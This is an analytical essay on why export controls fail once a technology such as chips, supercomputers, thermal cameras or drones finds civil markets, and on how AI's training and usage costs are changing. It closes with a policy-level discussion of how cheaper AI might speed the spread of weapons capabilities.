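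Cryptography was also unusually hard to control, because once the software was written, people could copy it for free and send it abroad over the internet without passing through customs. Giving up control was easier because encryption mostly protects people. The NSA lost some of its ability to read foreign messages, but American banks and businesses became safer. A government might fight much longer to keep control of software that was mainly useful for attack.

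### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit puts several transistors and their wiring on one piece of silicon. The first ones were slow, replaced only a handful of parts and cost many times as much as the separate parts, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. But designers of missiles and spacecraft wanted them because they were small and used little power. In 1961 Texas Instruments built the US Air Force a demonstration computer in which 587 integrated circuits did the work of 8,500 transistors and other components.

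Private buyers were more sceptical. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major chipmaker, decided not to use integrated circuits in its new System/360 computers. In *Anteing Up*, Slomovic (1988) credits two government decisions with getting the circuits into large-scale production. NASA chose them in 1962 for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the Air Force chose them soon afterwards for the Minuteman II nuclear missile. The table gives her figures for American sales.

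| Year | Total sales | Sales to the government | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

The government bought more integrated circuits every year, but other customers' purchases grew much faster, from $6 million in 1964 to $197 million in 1968. The government figures for the first three years are estimates, and other sources give different figures. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) puts the military share of 1964 sales at only about 65%, though this seems to be an average of what different companies reported. Both accounts show the civil share growing quickly.

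Prices fell at the same time. In *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*, Laws (2019) traces them through the work of the MIT laboratory that designed the Apollo computer. The laboratory's first integrated circuits, 64 handmade ones from Texas Instruments, cost $1,000 each. In early 1962 it bought 100 circuits from Fairchild Semiconductor that were simpler to make, at $43.50 each. The nearly 200,000 circuits for the first version of the Apollo computer cost an average of $20 to $30 each. In May 1964 Fairchild cut the price of some of its circuits from $25 to $5, the trade magazine Electronics (1964) reported. These were "industrial" versions, which differed from the military ones only in working over a narrower temperature range.

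That last cut came when the government was still buying most of the industry's output, so civil demand can't have caused the early fall in price. Fairchild apparently lowered its price to attract civil buyers. Under Wright's law it doesn't matter who the customer is, and in 1963 Apollo alone took 60% of American production. Slomovic thinks these large orders helped firms learn, and that the high prices the government paid for the first units gave them a reason to enter the business. The Air Force and NASA also wanted more than one supplier for each part, which spread know-how between companies.

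Production improved through better technique as well as practice. Fairchild struggled to meet Apollo's orders until a technician suggested growing a special layer of silicon on each wafer, a method others had recently developed for transistors. The share of working circuits then rose more than 25-fold.

Civil buyers added scale. The Apollo programme bought about a million integrated circuits in all, while the computer maker Burroughs planned to buy 20 million for a single series of machines, more than any space programme was going to order. A twentyfold rise in output is more than four doublings, which at a learning rate of 30% would cut the cost of each circuit by almost 80%.

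The government also lost bargaining power with its suppliers. Because their factories were short of capacity, the main chipmakers lost interest in Apollo's exacting tests and paperwork. Most of the chips that flew to the Moon came from Philco-Ford, which set up a special production line as it tried to get back into the business. The military share of American semiconductor sales fell from 50% in 1960 to 10% in 1979, and weapons began to use chips less advanced than the best civil ones.

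The American government did little to keep chips from civil buyers at home in the 1960s. Bell Laboratories had feared that officials would classify the transistor, so it told the military only a week before announcing it in public. The Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme, which the Pentagon began in 1979 to develop chips for weapons, is a better test of restriction. By 1988 it had cost nearly $1 billion. The Pentagon restricted both the chips and the methods of making them to stop the Soviet Union from copying them.

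Intel refused to join the Pentagon's chip programme and Advanced Micro Devices also stayed out, partly because of these restrictions. By 1988 Intel was about to release a civil processor, the 80486, with more than a million transistors. General Electric was paying for a similar programme of its own, about a year behind the Pentagon's. The companies that had joined had spent about $300 million of their own money and were pressing for permission to sell the results to civil customers. By then most of the money for chip development came from outside the Pentagon, which could restrict only the work it paid for.

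Export controls can still help make a product hard to get in one group of countries while it is cheap and common in another. Western governments restricted chip sales to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and the Soviet chip industry remained years behind, although its own weaknesses were probably as important as the controls.

### High-performance computers

Weapons laboratories and weather forecasters were among the first buyers of supercomputers. A Cray-1, the leading machine of the late 1970s, cost around $9 million. Such computers are useful for designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes, so the United States required a licence to sell them to countries such as China and Russia.

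The rule depended on a performance threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) explains that MTOPS indicates a computer's raw speed, not how well it does any particular job. Officials had to keep raising the threshold because ordinary computers kept reaching it. Apple's Power Mac G4 was over the limit for some countries when it launched in 1999, and Apple advertised it as the first personal computer the government had classed as a weapon.

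| Date | Threshold for countries such as China and Russia |
|---|---|
| 1993 | About 200 MTOPS |
| 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, higher for civil ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions to the control threshold for computers, which rose nearly a thousandfold in about eight years. The threshold doubled about every ten months, compared with about every two years under Moore's law, so faster chips explain only part of the rise. Officials justified the 2002 threshold by citing a server with 32 Intel Itanium processors. Each processor provided about 6,000 MTOPS, and the rest of the performance came from combining many of them in one machine.

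Officials said the threshold had to rise because such servers would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies that the President's report named as makers and found that only Unisys was producing them. None had shipped any in the first three months of the year, according to a market research firm. Some companies had no plans to make one because there was too little software and the market was too small.

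An association of computer companies had requested the change. Industry representatives told officials that China was the important long-term market and that foreign firms would capture it if the threshold stayed the same. GAO found no independent study supporting the government's claims. It had made a similar complaint about the 1996 relaxation, which was based on a Stanford University study. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), that study lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable.

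Controls can weaken before a product becomes common, because firms that expect to sell it lobby for permission. Civil demand still drives the change, but it does so through politics, and the price doesn't have to fall first.

A stronger argument for giving up the controls was that a buyer could link many ordinary computers into a cluster. GAO itself concluded in 2000 that clustering had made the controls ineffective, and the State Department defended the 2002 decision on the same grounds. But the Department of Defense found in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine. Both could be right, because a cluster does well when a problem splits into separate pieces and badly when the computers must keep exchanging results.

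The controls also failed to keep some computers from military buyers. According to *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, the 1996 changes left exporters to decide whether a buyer was military. In 1997 several computers went without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military buyer in China. Congress then required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before such sales. GAO reported in 2002 that the government still could not check what many of the computers in China were being used for.

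When the United States raised its threshold alone, the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum that coordinates controls on dual-use goods, had not agreed to the change, but other countries soon accepted it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced in December that the general control level would rise from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, in line with changes the members had made a year earlier. The United States replaced MTOPS with a different measure in 2006 and continued to raise the limit. Newer export controls on AI chips also rely on performance thresholds.

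If the aim is to keep rivals a few years behind the best machines, the threshold has to rise as those machines improve, so raising it is not necessarily a failure. But anyone can buy machines below the threshold, so a weapons designer who needed a certain amount of computing in 1993 could buy it openly a few years later.

### Night vision

Cryptography and computing both benefited from the same cheap chips, so they are not really separate tests. Night vision allows a closer comparison between two devices that do similar jobs for similar military buyers.

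An image intensifier amplifies faint light, such as starlight. The light knocks electrons loose from a thin coating inside a vacuum tube. A plate of microscopic channels multiplies the electrons, which then strike a screen and make it glow green or white. The best tubes, which American forces have used since the 1980s, have a coating of gallium arsenide. A thermal camera detects the heat objects give off, so it works in total darkness. Early military thermal cameras had to be cooled to very low temperatures. Honeywell and Texas Instruments developed uncooled ones in the 1980s under secret military contracts. These use a grid of tiny sensors that work at room temperature.

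The US government declassified the uncooled technology in the early 1990s, and civil buyers gradually appeared. Fire brigades used the cameras to find people in smoke, electricians to find overheating cables, and builders to find missing insulation. Cadillac offered thermal night vision in a car from 2000, for about $2,000, but dropped it a few years later because too few drivers wanted it. In 2014, two American firms, FLIR and Seek Thermal, began selling thermal cameras that plugged into a phone.

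High-grade intensifiers have far fewer civil users. Americans can legally buy them, and some hunters, pilots and hobbyists do, but armed forces and police buy most of them. The table compares rough US retail prices.

| Period | Uncooled thermal camera | High-grade intensifier, single eyepiece |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2000 | About $20,000 for a firefighter's camera | $3,000 to $4,000 |
| Mid-2010s | $200 to $350 for a phone attachment | $3,000 to $4,000 |
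| Mid-2020s | Under $300 for a sharper phone attachment | $3,000 to $4,000 |

The first phone attachments had a very coarse picture and would not survive a fire as a firefighter's camera would, so the table overstates how much the price of the same performance fell. Even so, fire brigades once had to raise money to buy a basic thermal camera, and later a plumber could afford one without planning the purchase. The intensifier's price hardly changed before inflation, so in real terms it fell by a little under half in 25 years, or around 2.5% a year, while its quality improved.

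Thermal sensors also became easier to get than high-grade intensifier tubes. Several Chinese companies now make uncooled thermal sensors in large numbers. The United States still controls the export of the better cameras, but it has eased the rules for low-resolution ones and for those that show no more than nine pictures a second, which is too slow for most weapon sights. Only a handful of companies make high-grade intensifier tubes, and governments guard them closely. In 2007 ITT, then a leading American maker, agreed to pay $100 million for illegally sending technical data to China and other countries, which it had done partly to cut manufacturing costs. In 2020 the French government stopped an American company from buying Photonis, the main European maker.

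This is what the low-demand argument predicts, and US law makes the evidence a little stronger. Americans have been free to buy image intensifiers for decades, so the export ban can't be the only reason the civil market stayed small. Most people have little use for a $3,000 device that lets them see in the dark.

Differences in how the two devices are built weaken this comparison. Factories make thermal sensors many at a time on silicon wafers, with methods borrowed from the chip industry. An intensifier is a vacuum tube that skilled workers assemble and seal one by one, so it might have stayed fairly expensive even with millions of buyers. The armed forces have also bought hundreds of thousands of tubes, so a lack of production experience can't be the only reason they are expensive, although doubling that total takes a long time.

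Cheaper rivals may also have taken the intensifier's civil market. In the 1990s dealers sold simple Soviet-designed intensifiers for a few hundred dollars, and these were good enough for many hobbyists. Digital cameras then improved in low light, and by 2018 a colour night-vision camera cost about $800. If a cheap substitute satisfies ordinary buyers, the best version may never sell in large numbers.

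### Small drones in Ukraine

Cheap small drones, by contrast, sold first to civil buyers. In 2013 the Chinese company DJI released the Phantom, a ready-to-fly camera drone, for about $700. Hobbyists also built racing drones, which they flew using video goggles. Both used motion sensors, batteries and processors that the phone industry had already made cheap. Armed forces already had small drones, but even the hand-launched Raven, the most common American model, cost tens of thousands of dollars.

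After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian volunteers began fixing explosives to racing drones, known as FPV ("first-person view") drones, and flying them into vehicles and trenches. Ukrainian officials put the country's output of drones of all types at roughly 2 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Their figures of 7 or 8 million for 2026 were a mix of targets and factory capacity, not counts of drones delivered.

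A basic FPV drone has usually cost around $400 to $500. In early 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million of them for 110 billion hryvnias (roughly $2.6 billion), or a little under $600 each. One American copy of the Shahed costs $55,000, which would buy more than 90 FPV drones at the ministry's price. The two do very different jobs, since an FPV drone usually flies only 10 to 20 kilometres and a Shahed can fly many hundreds.

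Prices did not fall much as output doubled, because most of the parts had already been through many doublings in the consumer market and military orders added little to the total. Buyers also raised their requirements to include larger drones, radios that resist jamming and, in some cases, a fibre-optic cable many kilometres long, which makes jamming impossible. Versions for night attacks carry an uncooled thermal camera, often a Chinese one. A high-grade intensifier would cost several times as much as the drone.

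Controls on drones came late and have had limited success. DJI suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, and China began requiring licences to export certain drones and parts in September 2023. The Russian and Ukrainian armies still got what they needed, partly through resellers in other countries. Parts are hard to control because customs officers can't easily tell whether a small electric motor will end up in a toy or a weapon.

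Drones are cheap and widespread weapons, but their buyers still depend heavily on China, which makes most of the world's small motors, batteries and drone electronics. A determined Chinese export ban would cause serious trouble until other suppliers caught up, so Ukrainian firms have been making more of their own parts.

These drones also needed know-how, but of a kind that spreads quickly. A good pilot takes weeks or months to train, compared with ten years for a nuclear weapons designer. Hobbyists had already openly worked out much of how to build and fly such drones. Russia soon copied what worked, and armed groups elsewhere have used similar drones.

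### What civil demand changes

Civil buyers seem to weaken control in several ways. They pay for production on a scale that armed forces can't match, give foreign firms a reason to enter the business, and make restrictions costly for domestic firms. That last effect may matter as much as price. American computer companies got the control threshold for their servers raised before those servers were on sale, and encryption rules changed after years of pressure from firms that were losing customers.

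Civil demand also depends on state control. Uncooled thermal cameras could hardly have found a mass market while the technology was secret, and their price fell after the government declassified it. Restricting a technology early may keep its market small, which keeps the product expensive and the restriction easy to enforce. Once the state lifts the restriction, the market can grow and the price can fall. Neither the low-demand argument nor its rivals fully explain such a case, because the economic effects followed from a political choice.

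People remember failed controls much better than successful ones. The government's attempt to stop encryption, which everyone now uses, is famous, but hardly anyone can name a special alloy or machine part that stayed on an export list for forty years and never spread. The cases here are also biased, since most are technologies that found large civil markets. They offer some evidence of how controls fail when a technology finds such a market, but not of how often technologies find one.

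A fairer test would follow every item on an export control list from, say, 1980. For each one, a researcher would record whether civil demand grew, how the price changed, and who could buy or make the item twenty years later. Items that had dropped off the list would need extra care, because governments remove some goods when controls have failed and others because nobody wants them any more. Until someone does this, the intensifier tube shows that a restricted product can stay scarce for decades without attracting much attention.

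## Is AI becoming cheap in the way consumer electronics did?

AI had civilian buyers much sooner than the integrated circuit did. More than a billion people use it, and private companies pay for most of its development. If a large market makes a technology cheap, AI should be getting cheap quickly. The price of doing what the best systems could already do a year ago is indeed falling quickly, but building the best systems costs more every year.

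A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a huge set of numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the model, which means running vast amounts of text and other data through many chips for weeks or months. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date, has become more expensive, but the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, called the fixed-capability cost, has fallen.

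### The rising cost of the best models

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and expected it to exceed $1 billion by 2027. For models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, the biggest expenses were chips and staff, at tens of millions of dollars each, while energy made up 2% to 6% of the total.

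*Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a faster rate, with training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. This fits two of Epoch AI's other estimates. The computation used in a frontier training run has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives about 3.4. Each calculation gets cheaper, but developers buy so many more that the total cost still rises. They buy more because more computation has consistently produced better models.

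The record cost of a single training run has risen more slowly. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026. The most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, so the record has roughly doubled every year. Developers now publish very little about how they train their models, so the data may leave out some of the most expensive recent runs.

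These estimates also count only the energy and the part of the chips' working life that one run uses up. A newcomer would have to pay for failed experiments and researchers as well. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. About $2.4 billion went on serving customers, and an estimated $5.9 billion or more on training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

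The computing bill for AI is still growing fast. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. A company that wants to compete with Anthropic probably needs billions of dollars a year, so the cost of one training run is a poor guide to the cost of entering the market.

### The falling cost of the same result

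Companies usually charge for access to a model by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than the average word. In June 2020 a million tokens from OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $60. By February 2025 Google was charging 10 cents for a million tokens from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 600-fold fall, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). The newer model was also far better than GPT-3, and beat even GPT-4 on most tests.

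The price per token can still mislead, because many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model that costs half as much per token but uses four times as many tokens costs twice as much to use. The cost of reaching a set score on a test is a better measure. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that this cost has fallen by a factor of five to ten every year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

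To work out why prices fell, they looked separately at open models to exclude price cuts that came from competition, and they divided out the fall in hardware prices. They attribute the remaining threefold fall each year to better algorithms.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. One example uses FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

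Developers can save money by training a small model to imitate a large one's reasoning, which researchers call distillation. They can also train a model to reason more briefly, or find ways to produce each token with less computation. Epoch warns that heavily distilled models tend to do better on tests than in real work, so costs may be falling more slowly than test results suggest. Models below a certain size probably can't do general work, however well developers train them.

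Using the newest models got more expensive over the same period. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models on tests was rising 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Some frontier prices have since fallen. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5 did.

Businesses are paying less per token too. Roytburg (2026) reports figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. American firms paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, down 41% from $1.15 in March. Some of the fall came from customers moving to cheaper models, so these figures don't track the cost of a fixed level of capability. Frontier models' share of usage dropped from 53% to 45% in about a month.

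Still, customers can switch to cheaper models only if those models are good enough. According to *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026), mid-priced models deliver 90% of the best models' capability at a sixth of the cost. That is good value for routine work, but the missing 10% may include the hardest tasks, which some customers need most.

### Why cheaper training also helps the leaders

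The cost of training a model to a fixed standard has also fallen. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives some early examples. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

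They express a model's performance, p, as:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

In this formula, i is the money a developer spends on computing for training, f_h converts that money into calculations, and f_a converts the calculations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Either improvement lets developers reach an existing level of performance for less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets them train a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

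Suppose a model can do something new, such as find flaws in software, once its performance passes a certain level. A large company is the first to train such a model. As chips and algorithms improve, a smaller company trains one too, and eventually an individual can afford to. By then, the large company has used the same improvements to train a much better model.

This account first assumes that budgets stay constant, but the leaders have increased their spending faster than anyone else, which widens the gap. A rough calculation with newer figures shows the size of this effect. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If a dollar also buys 49% more computation each year, the cost of reaching that capability falls about ninefold a year. The table starts with a frontier model that costs $100 million to train and assumes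 that the leader's spending rises 3.5-fold a year.

| Year | Training the best model | Matching the best model of year 1 | Matching the previous year's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $100 million | – |
| 2 | $350 million | $11 million | $11 million |
| 3 | $1.2 billion | $1.2 million | $39 million |
| 4 | $4.3 billion | $140,000 | $137 million |

A small firm can soon afford to match the original model, and later a university department can too. A developer that stays one year behind the leader pays about 3% of what the leader pays, but its costs also rise 3.5-fold every year. If its budget grows more slowly than that, it falls further behind even though its models keep improving.

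Real followers would probably do worse than the table suggests, because it assumes they know the newest methods. OpenAI published the design and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think such methods now spread mainly through leaks, staff who change jobs and independent rediscovery. The table also leaves out salaries and data. But the leader's spending can't rise 3.5-fold a year for very long, and followers could keep up more easily once that growth slowed.

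Leaders also lose their advantage when better performance stops being useful. Programs could read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so spending more on that task gains almost nothing. In financial trading or a lawsuit, though, the side with a slightly better model may win repeatedly, so even a small lead can be worth a lot.

### How far behind open-weight models are

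Most people who want a capable model don't need to train one. They can download an open-weight model, whose developer has already paid for the training and lets anyone run the trained parameters.

The best open-weight models are usually less than a year behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January, based on an index that combines many tests of capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about three months for the year before, and longer lags for particular skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) covers a British government study of hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares eight tests with private questions to nine with public ones.

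| Test | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch's general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, British government, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, Epoch, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Open-weight models do better on public tests than on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to real work. FutureSearch also cites a similar estimate from the US government's AI evaluators, who put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

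The AI newsletter Interconnects describes open models as always catching up. Once they can do a task, that task becomes far cheaper, but by then closed models can do other, more valuable things.

The short lag also depends on companies giving away models that were expensive to train. Many of the best of these models come from Chinese firms. By Epoch's count, China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If Chinese firms stopped giving their models away, or their government stopped them, the lag could grow even as the cost of computing continued to fall.

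### Running a model at home

The largest open-weight models need far more memory than an ordinary computer has, so home users have to run smaller ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, which then cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag may be longer in everyday use, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests.

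Home users have gained a lot from better models, even without better machines. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 gigabytes of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. In that time, the best model it could run went from 10 to 47 on an index of test results, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026). The improvement is large, but the scores don't support the article's claim of a 4.7-fold rise in intelligence, because a score of 40 on such an index doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 20.

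*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found similar progress on ordinary chat questions. In April 2024 the best models for local machines matched or beat a much larger open model on 28% of the questions, and by August 2025 the share had risen to 78%. The best consumer machines also went from having 10 to 20 gigabytes of memory available for AI in 2020 to 128 to 512 gigabytes five years later.

### The case that AI is a consumer technology

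AI has a large civilian market, which nuclear weapons and fighter aircraft lack. If development costs $12 billion a year, a billion customers sharing the cost would each pay $12 a year, while ten governments would each pay $1.2 billion. A developer can also copy a finished model for almost nothing, as with encryption software, whereas a factory has to build each missile separately.

Running copies of an AI model costs money, but much less than customers pay. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent about 15% of it on serving customers. The company could therefore cut prices a long way before it lost money on each answer, though lower prices would leave it less to spend on research.

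Competition is already pushing AI prices down. OpenAI has cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% since launch, and according to Ramp, OpenAI's customers pay about half as much per token as Anthropic's. Open-weight models give buyers more choice, although only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models.

AI chips also seem to be following a learning curve. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or roughly 1.3 doublings a year. If all the computing power ever sold has grown at a similar rate, a 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar means the cost of computing falls by about 26% with each doubling. That is slightly more than the 23% fall for solar panels, but much less than the 44% fall for transistors. Three years of data isn't enough to show whether growing sales caused the fall.

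### The case that AI depends on a few suppliers

Buyers of consumer electronics can choose from many manufacturers, but developers of the most advanced AI depend on a few chip suppliers. Chips designed by the American company Nvidia provided more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. An Nvidia H100 chip cost about $26,000 that year. According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, designing such a chip takes a year or more at companies with tens of thousands of employees.

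TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory the chips need. The most advanced factories use light to print silicon with patterns smaller than a virus, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that do this. A standard machine costs roughly $200 million, and the newest type costs nearly twice as much.

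Other firms could in principle enter these businesses, but they would need know-how as well as money. According to Epoch, this is why chip designers have TSMC make their chips instead of trying to copy its skills. American export controls cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC, and its AI chips have been made through a separate supply chain. Huawei's chips made up about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

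A developer also needs a data centre to house the chips. Epoch estimates that a typical one drawing one gigawatt costs $38 billion to build and equip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading system of 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and nine gigawatts of power if past trends continued.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the largest developers were planning to spend tens to hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure, well beyond their profits. Epoch AI thinks a lack of finance is unlikely to stop them soon. Smaller developers can rent chips, but the owner may want to keep them for its own models.

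Some of the high price of AI chips is profit. By Epoch's figures, Google's TPU v6e chip has about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. But the comparison uses the price Google pays its manufacturing partners and the price Nvidia charges its customers, which includes Nvidia's high profit margin. A stronger rival could bring Nvidia's price down even if chip manufacturing didn't improve.

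### How transistors get cheaper as factories get more expensive

Factories make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, and a newer, more expensive factory can fit many more transistors on each one.

Suppose an old factory cost $5 billion, a new one costs $20 billion, and both process the same number of wafers over their lifetimes. If each new wafer holds eight times as many transistors, the building cost per transistor halves, even though the cost of entry has quadrupled. If each new wafer holds only three times as many, the building cost per transistor rises by a third.

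The new factory also needs enough customers to stay busy, which helps explain why so few companies are left at the leading edge.

AI computing keeps getting cheaper even if, as Creative Strategies says, the cost per transistor is now rising for the newest chips. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but does around 200 times as much work. Designers did this partly by packing in more transistors and partly by arranging them for the calculations AI needs. Specialised chips can therefore improve for a while even if transistors don't get cheaper.

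Developers have also learned to use less precise numbers. Halving the bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch thinks most of this gain has already been made, because the formats can't shrink much further.

### Memory and graphics cards for everyone else

AI companies are competing with ordinary buyers for some parts. The firms that make memory for AI chips also make it for phones, cars and games consoles, and Epoch reports that AI demand raised prices in all these industries in 2025. That December, Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply larger customers.

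The pressure on memory seems to have continued into 2026. In May, Epoch estimated that memory made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. Gaming graphics cards need memory too, and their processors come from the same kinds of factory as AI chips. The card that cost under $2,500 in August 2025 may therefore cost more now. This evidence is indirect, because shop prices also depend on stock, tariffs and demand for new games.

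Higher demand can raise a product's price for a while, even if it lowers production costs in the long run. A new chip factory takes years to build, and until it opens, buyers have to bid for what existing factories can make. Memory had already stopped getting cheaper before this shortage. Someone who wants to run AI at home may therefore have to pay more for a computer, even though the models improve every few months.

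### Which cost matters to whom

| Aim | Main expense | Recent cost | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the best model | Chips, research and staff | Billions of dollars a year | Rising |
| Train a match for last year's best | Computing and know-how | Perhaps 3% of the leader's current training bill | Rising with the leader's spending |
| Run a copy of an open-weight model | A graphics card or powerful computer | Under $2,500 for a top card in August 2025 | Falling for a fixed capability, if hardware prices hold |
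| Buy answers from a company | Tokens | 68 cents per million on average in September 2026 | Falling |

For most users, AI is becoming cheap in much the same way as consumer electronics did. A person who wants help with a letter or a small program doesn't need to own a data centre, just as a phone owner doesn't need to own a chip factory. For governments and companies that want to build the best models without depending on someone else, AI is more like making advanced chips, because they have to pay the entry cost themselves.

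Anyone with an open-weight model can copy it, change it and pass it on, whereas nobody can use a chip or a phone to make another one. Once a company has released such a model, the small number of chip factories does little to stop more people from getting it.

Chips still limit how much anyone can do with a copy of an AI model. Someone with one graphics card can run a model for a few tasks at a time, while a company with a million AI chips can run vast numbers of copies of the same model at once. In October 2026 Epoch estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million frontier AI agents working at the same time, or billions if they used efficient open models. Most of that capacity will belong to a few large companies.

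## How fast dangerous capabilities could spread and what controls can change

A language model can give advice and write software, but it can't supply uranium or a factory, so how much it helps someone who wants to build a weapon depends on what that person lacks. Cheaper AI should therefore speed up the spread of some dangerous capabilities much more than others.

### What is scarce

Building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and a plant to make it. For a biological weapon, expertise is harder to get than equipment. A cyberattack needs hardly any materials, and a good enough AI model can supply most of the expertise, so the scarce input is access to such a model.

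According to *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an online essay, AI will make the most difference where expertise is the main obstacle. Free expert advice would remove much of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, but a nuclear programme would still have to pay for enrichment and heavy manufacturing. Los Alamos and other research accounted for only about 8% of the Manhattan Project's spending, so an AI that did all that research for free would have saved little.

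This probably understates what AI could do for a nuclear programme today. Centrifuges have made enrichment plants much cheaper, so skill accounts for more of the remaining cost. Libya failed even with Khan's equipment. A government in that position might gain a lot from good engineering advice, but it would still need uranium, a site and several years of work that other countries might notice.

The essay's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The cult had plenty of money, but its attempts at biological weapons failed because its members did not understand what they were working with. Its nerve gas was poor quality and killed far fewer people than it might have. The essay concludes that better technical help would have made the cult's weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal.

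It is hard to know whether a model would have helped the cult. Some members had scientific training and the cult still failed, so it may have lacked more than information. Its members worked in secret and in a hurry, which makes it hard to learn from mistakes. A model could have pointed out some of their errors, but only if someone had noticed a problem and described it accurately.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI may make information easier to get. But they argue that a biological attacker also needs materials, access to special equipment and the tacit knowledge to use it.

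### What happens when novices get AI help

Two experiments from 2025 give quite different impressions of how much AI helps beginners. In a trial Anthropic reported that May, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with its Claude Opus 4 model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet.

The research group Active Site tested practical skill instead. In the summer of 2025, it had 153 novices attempt a set of laboratory tasks. Some novices could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the main sequence of tasks, so AI made no measurable difference to the completion rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but this could have been chance.

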